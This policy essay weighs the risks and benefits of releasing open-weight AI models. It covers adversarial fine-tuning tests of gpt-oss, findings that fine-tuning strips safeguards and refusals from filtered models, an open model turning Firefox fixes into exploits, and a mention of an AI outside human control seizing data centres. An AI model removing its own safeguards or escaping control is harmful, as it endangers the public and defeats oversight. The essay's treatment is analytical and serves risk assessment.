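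Zuckerberg's first answer therefore has some merit. But when O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage well. Adding one of the older safeguards made this less effective, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together. The researchers pointed out that anyone who can find such a passage can also read it without a model's help. That is less reassuring in Patel's example, where the user needs an explanation of why an experiment failed. A test of facts is a poor measure of a model's ability to provide one.

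Ten thousand steps isn't many either, since anyone able to run a few hundred can run more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues thought good training text would be harder to get. The harmless biology test and similar material they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make. Their own models were weak even for their size, and a much stronger model might infer things it had never read. Developers also have to filter the text before training, so the method can't help with models that people have already downloaded.

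### Testing what an attacker would have

In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Mowshowitz objected to how Meta had tested its largest model. Meta reported that the model did not significantly help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz would give this result some weight only if the testers had used a version without safeguards, since an attacker would have one. He thought testers should ideally also be able to fine-tune the model to make it stronger. The Center for AI Policy complained in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* that Meta had run "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system".

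Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI ran a test much closer to what Mowshowitz wanted. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers played the attacker and fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges that required it to break into a system and retrieve hidden text.

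OpenAI tested whether the altered model reached the level its safety framework calls "High", which in biology means roughly that it could give a novice real help in making a known weapon. The larger model did not, even with OpenAI's own training methods, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. OpenAI also examined whether the release would add much to what open models could already do in biology. Another open model scored as well or nearly as well on most tests, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase open models' biological abilities.

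Comparing a model only with those already available can let a long series of slight increases add up to a large one, because each release raises the baseline for the next. OpenAI's fixed threshold protects against this if the company applies it honestly to a model it wants to release. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the study's method but did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

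The finding also applied to one model in the summer of 2025. That May, Anthropic had announced that it could not rule out that its new closed model, Claude Opus 4, could give people with a basic scientific education significant help with such weapons. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models usually lag closed ones by six to twelve months. At that pace, open models of similar general ability would have arrived between November 2025 and May 2026. Their knowledge of biology may have lagged further, especially if their developers filtered the training text, but Patel's question had become much less hypothetical than in 2024.

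### Is it easier to hold models back or to live with them?

Zuckerberg also told Patel that AI would balance AI, an argument he drew from computer security. He said that someone who knew today about the flaws people will discover over the next year or two could break into almost any system, and that a very capable AI might have that knowledge. With open-source software, many people find flaws, and a single improvement can spread to banks, hospitals and governments. He expected widely shared AI to make the world safer in the same way. When Patel asked whether bioweapons worked like that, Zuckerberg said he did not know that everything did.

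There is good reason to doubt that defenders can keep up with attackers who have the same model. People's bodies can't be corrected overnight the way software can. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, which starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source, calls them "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". Even in computer security, the defender may need an advantage. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta fights harmful content by building AI systems smarter than those of its adversaries, and Mowshowitz replied in July that giving everyone the same model removes this advantage. In an open letter that month, Zuckerberg instead argued, as TIME reported, that companies and governments could deal with smaller bad actors because they have far more computing power. Mowshowitz saw no reason to assume that extra computing power would decide such contests.

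In the companion post, Mowshowitz discussed two people who were more favourable to open models than he was. One was Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, which publishes open models. She argued that if biological weapons really are so deadly and hard to defend against, the world will be in serious trouble with or without open AI, so she doubted that restricting knowledge was the best solution. Mowshowitz thought arguments of this form usually support restriction until someone has the better solution. Suppose open models double the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, they add 1 in 10,000, but if it was 1 in 100, they add 1 in 100, so restraint prevents more risk in the more dangerous world. He added that many crimes are rare mainly because they take work and do not occur to people, and that a capable assistant changes both. His reply is convincing as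 long as the danger comes from people a model would help. If it comes mostly from expert teams who do not need one, Belrose is right that holding back models would achieve little.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thought the risks were real but manageable. He feared that an AI outside human control could take over large data centres, and argued that open models would be much safer if society first properly controlled computing power. Mowshowitz read the general idea as a call for civilisation to prepare itself to withstand whatever the released models can do.

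Mowshowitz compared the choice to an approaching pandemic. A government can let the disease spread, take enough precautions to suppress it, or do something in between and manage the consequences. He thought most countries had chosen the middle course with Covid-19 and that it had gone badly. Critch's proposal was the middle course for AI, and Mowshowitz considered it "definitely strictly harder" than preventing anyone from training and releasing the dangerous models. He argued that either policy requires control over large data centres, but that once the weights are public, the authorities must also monitor what people do with much smaller machines, perhaps even personal computers and phones.

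The hardware figures support him on this point. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,000 chips, but the finished model fits in the memory of eight if each parameter takes up one byte. Inspectors trying to detect forbidden training runs could therefore look for installations about 2,000 times larger than those needed to run the finished model. Mowshowitz also observed that suppression would be more practical than he had thought if Zuckerberg was right that energy is the main limit on AI. The reason is presumably that a data centre that needs its own power station is hard to hide.

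But "strictly" goes too far. Prevention has to work on every capable developer in every country, and a single release defeats it, while defences that work only partly still do some good. Society also needs many of these defences even if weights stay closed, because attackers may steal closed models or buy access to them, so only part of the cost of defence is due to open weights. Mowshowitz is right if prevention can hold. The case for prevention is strongest in biology, where defence is slow, and weakest for fraud and ordinary hacking, where attackers have other tools and defenders can respond quickly.

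The two approaches can also be combined. A reader of the companion post suggested requiring developers to offer a model through a controlled service for a while before releasing its weights, so that people could find problems while the developer could still withdraw it. One reply was that such a trial would reveal little about an open release if the safeguards stayed on. The developer can partly address that objection by attacking an unprotected copy of the model in the meantime, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

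## Who gains and who loses when a strong model's weights are free?

In the April 2024 interview, Zuckerberg answered questions about misuse partly by telling Patel that a concentration of AI "has the potential to be as dangerous as it being widespread". He was especially worried about an untrustworthy government or company having a far stronger AI than anyone else's. Patel asked whether he meant that it could overthrow the American government. "Or just cause a lot of mayhem," Zuckerberg said. He thought the best protection was good open-source AI that becomes the standard, so that nobody gets far ahead.

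In July 2024, Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* counted Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist on Meta's board, among those who feared that new rules would effectively outlaw open models and leave most of the benefits to a tiny cartel of AI companies.

Few people would dispute that one actor with overwhelming AI is dangerous, but releasing weights may not prevent this. A release gives everyone a finished model, but not the chips and staff needed to make the next one, and a developer can publish one model while keeping a better one. Open weights offer much less protection against the secretive actor Zuckerberg described than against a company that raises its prices or cuts customers off, since those customers can switch to a model they run themselves.

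Mowshowitz takes concentrated power seriously too. In August 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that many problems get easier if one group controls the strongest AI, because that group doesn't have to keep up with more ruthless competitors and can reserve some decisions for people. But everyone else then has to trust that group. If many groups have such AI, competition pushes them all to hand it more and more decisions, and nobody controls where that leads. "None of these decisions are good," he said. He thought the people who worry most about concentrated power often just hope that superintelligent AI is not real, and so overlook the other problem.

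### Do shared defences keep up?

Zuckerberg used software security as his model for how widespread AI could be safe. In his analogy, a very capable AI is like an attacker from a year or two in the future, and the defence is to share fixes. He conceded that other threats, such as bioweapons, might not work this way.

Even in software, the fix has to reach users before an attacker can exploit the flaw. The Firefox browser's developers work in the open, so they publish corrected code before users receive the update. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn those fixes into working attacks. It did this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. The public fixes showed the model where to look, and because its weights were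 public too, no company could have cut off an attacker's access. Browser makers can respond by sending out updates faster, but organisations that are slow to install them are harder to protect.

Zuckerberg also gave Patel two accounts of defence that do not fit together well. He said that an attacker with a weaker AI will have less success against a system that a stronger AI protects, but he also wanted an "even and balanced playing field", on which the attacker's AI would not be weaker.

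In the companion post, Mowshowitz applied a similar objection to email services and social media, which have to filter out bogus content. When both sides have equally good AI, filtering works only if recognising such content is easier than producing it, even though the attacker chooses where and how to strike. He doubted this was true in many cases.

He is more convincing about spam and fraud than about software flaws. A spam filter has to classify every new message, and the sender can keep rewriting until one gets through. A repaired flaw stays repaired however good the attacker's model is, so defenders with an equal model can win if they search first. If the strongest models stay closed for some months and their developers let defenders use them, the defenders get the head start that the time travellers have in Zuckerberg's comparison. Immediate release removes that head start. But keeping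 the weights closed lets a few companies decide which defenders get help, which is the kind of power Zuckerberg worried about.

### Mowshowitz's winners and losers

In the companion post, Mowshowitz also considered who would benefit if Meta released its largest Llama 3 model, which was still in training, assuming no other company yet offered a model a full generation ahead. He called China the "obvious big winner", along with non-state groups and America's other rivals. They would have a model close to the best, could use it to help train better ones, and would not pay Meta any fees the licence required. He also expected the release to benefit science, businesses that could build on the model for free, and people who wanted full control over a strong model.

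OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic would lose, because they would have to compete with a free model. Smaller labs might do even worse, since it could make their products pointless. Mowshowitz also listed the United States as a big loser. He argued that the level playing field people value depends on the superior resources of America, its allies and certain companies, and that handing the technology to everyone gives away part of that advantage. He was unsure how large these effects would be and wrote that he would not be shocked if most people shrugged.

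Mowshowitz also thought Llama 3's licence could put American companies in many industries at a disadvantage. The licence required the largest companies to negotiate with Meta and barred everyone from using the model's output to improve other language models. Meta can sue an American company that breaks these terms, but a company in China can ignore them at little risk.

Mowshowitz probably overestimated this effect. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to negotiate with Meta, so almost every American bank, retailer and software company could use the model for free. Meta also dropped the ban on training other models when it released the large one. Dean Ball, an American policy writer, pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *Llama 3.1 and the "Path Forward"* that developers could now use the model's output to train smaller, more specialised models. But Mowshowitz was right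 that a licence does little to restrain people whom Meta cannot sue. By 2024 researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

### The case for open models

Ball welcomed the release of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model in July 2024. He expected competition to push its price down because any cloud company can offer it, whereas the developer of a closed model sets the price. Businesses could build on Llama without depending on a single supplier. Researchers could, for the first time, study the inside of a leading model, which they can't do through paid access.

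Some research depends on open weights. The Cognitive Revolution's episode with Mowshowitz discussed a 2026 experiment on small open models that developers had trained not to describe themselves as conscious. The training had also made the models less likely to attribute minds to animals, and the researchers reversed both effects by changing the models' internal activity. Outsiders cannot run such an experiment on a model they can only query.

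Ball also thought people who had called for strict limits were looking "a bit silly". One group's proposal would have effectively banned open models much weaker than Llama 3.1, and another group had wanted to make releasing such a model a crime. His criticism of those proposals is fair, but it does not apply to Mowshowitz, who had already judged a model of this class more than 99% likely to be safe and was worried about its successors. Ball accepted that later models might prove him wrong.

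Ball thought the disagreement often depends on what people expect AI to become. If it spreads through many devices and services as another layer of computing, a large supply of competing models is healthy. If it leads to a single superintelligence that runs much of the economy, giving everyone the weights is a much stranger idea. He has since become head of strategic futures at OpenAI. In 2026 he signed an open letter on pacing AI development, though he said he had a temporary slowdown in mind.

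### Who leads now, and by how much

Mowshowitz was right that Chinese companies would do well in open models, but Llama's weights were not the main reason. Chinese developers did borrow from Meta. In 2023 the start-up 01.AI used Llama's architecture (the general design of the network) for its Yi models but trained its own weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned two Llama models on answers from its reasoning model, R1, but it had designed and trained R1's underlying model itself.

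More recently, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling closed models from the American company Anthropic, which means training its own model on their output. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* describes the pattern of Kimi K3's test results as some support for the accusation. If Kratsios is right, a competitor can learn a good deal from a model without having its weights.

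In July 2026 Kimi K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the previous month, in the Arena ranking of text models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it also cost 40% less. But a joint British and American government evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it significantly below the newest closed models at tasks such as developing attacks on software.

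Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the gap had grown by a day every day since because no better open model had appeared. The leading American open model was Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December. Muse Spark Open, which Meta had advertised in October as the most capable American open-weight model, held that position for less than seven weeks.

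Other estimates put the gap at four to eight months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Epoch AI (2026) averaged the gap for the best open models since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity, as does an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute cited in The Decoder.

| Source | When | Open models compared | Behind closed models by |
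|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best available, general ability | 4 months on average |
| British institute, in The Decoder | Mid-2026 | Best available, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
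| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, general ability | 177 days |

The differences come partly from the choice of tests and models. The true gap may also be wider than the general scores suggest. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

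Zuckerberg predicted in his July 2024 letter that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. They did not, and no other company's open models have overtaken the closed ones. By Raschka's measure, Llama's 405-billion-parameter model was 71 days behind closed models at its release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind more than two years later. If closed models now improve more in a month than they did in 2024, the same lag means a larger difference in ability.

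### What free models did to the companies that charge

Mowshowitz called a free Llama the ultimate predatory pricing attack "in a zero marginal cost world". Readers of the companion post objected that serving another customer does cost something. A company that downloads the weights saves its share of the training cost but still pays for chips and electricity. A closed model can therefore keep its customers if it is good enough to justify its higher price.

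So far the largest closed developers have done well. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion, although Platformer had written that models of similar quality were bad news for anyone selling a $20 monthly subscription. They thought hardly anyone had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Serious competition from open models may therefore have begun only in mid-2026, too recently to show its full effect on revenue. Anthropic might also have earned more without open models.

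Moonshot and Z.ai rose to the top by releasing weights themselves, so not all smaller labs suffered as Mowshowitz feared. They may not be able to afford to continue, though. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight labs to be the first to run into funding difficulties, possibly before the end of 2026.

It is harder to say whether the United States lost. American businesses gain because they can run Kimi on their own computers and adapt it, but the country may be worse off as a competitor for technological leadership. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the country's bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

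### What governments have done

The day after the roundup came out, the US Department of Homeland Security announced an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. It included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not Zuckerberg. Alejandro Mayorkas, who led the department, said he had deliberately left out social media companies, so Zuckerberg's absence is not evidence that the government disapproved of open weights. Mowshowitz thought disapproval would have been justified, and wrote in the following week's issue that Zuckerberg had shown "a complete disregard" for American national security and competitiveness and for existential risks. He would still have invited Zuckerberg, to impress those concerns on him.

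California's SB 1047 raised the question of who is responsible for a modified model. The bill required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from copies that other people had modified. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ operations, nearly three times the computation used for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Mowshowitz saw real problems with the bill's definition of a derivative model. Legislators later amended the bill so that anyone who spent at least $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model would become the developer of a new one.

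For a model with 405 billion parameters, that threshold is about 12 trillion tokens of fine-tuning, not far below the 15 trillion Meta used for the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The original developer would therefore have kept its duty of care for almost every modified copy, a much heavier burden for a company that cannot withdraw its weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

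The federal government was more favourable to open weights. In July 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, weighed their marginal risk against benefits such as innovation and wider participation. *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, by the law firm Fenwick, says the agency advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and then act on it. This meant no immediate restrictions, but the government could still limit some powerful models later.

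The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. It let developers decide whether to release weights and argued that American open models could become global standards in business and research. Mowshowitz had counted a release as a loss for the United States because rivals could use the model, whereas the plan treated foreign use as a source of influence. Congress has taken up the same idea in a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, The Star reported in September 2026 (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

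Other bills would restrict the most capable models, open or closed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three that were before Congress in early December and described no separate system for open weights. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before developers deploy them. Checks before release matter most for open weights, because an order to stop comes too late once people have downloaded them.

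The third bill, the FRONTIER Act, also addresses California's problem of modified models. The July version gave a federal official 180 days to define a substantial modification, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The sponsor has since revised the bill.

An American law would do little to constrain a developer that publishes its weights from China. Mowshowitz doubted in August 2026 that every developer of open models would voluntarily leave out dangerous knowledge. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, replied that the developers might not have the final say, because the Chinese authorities already review models before release and have delayed some of them.
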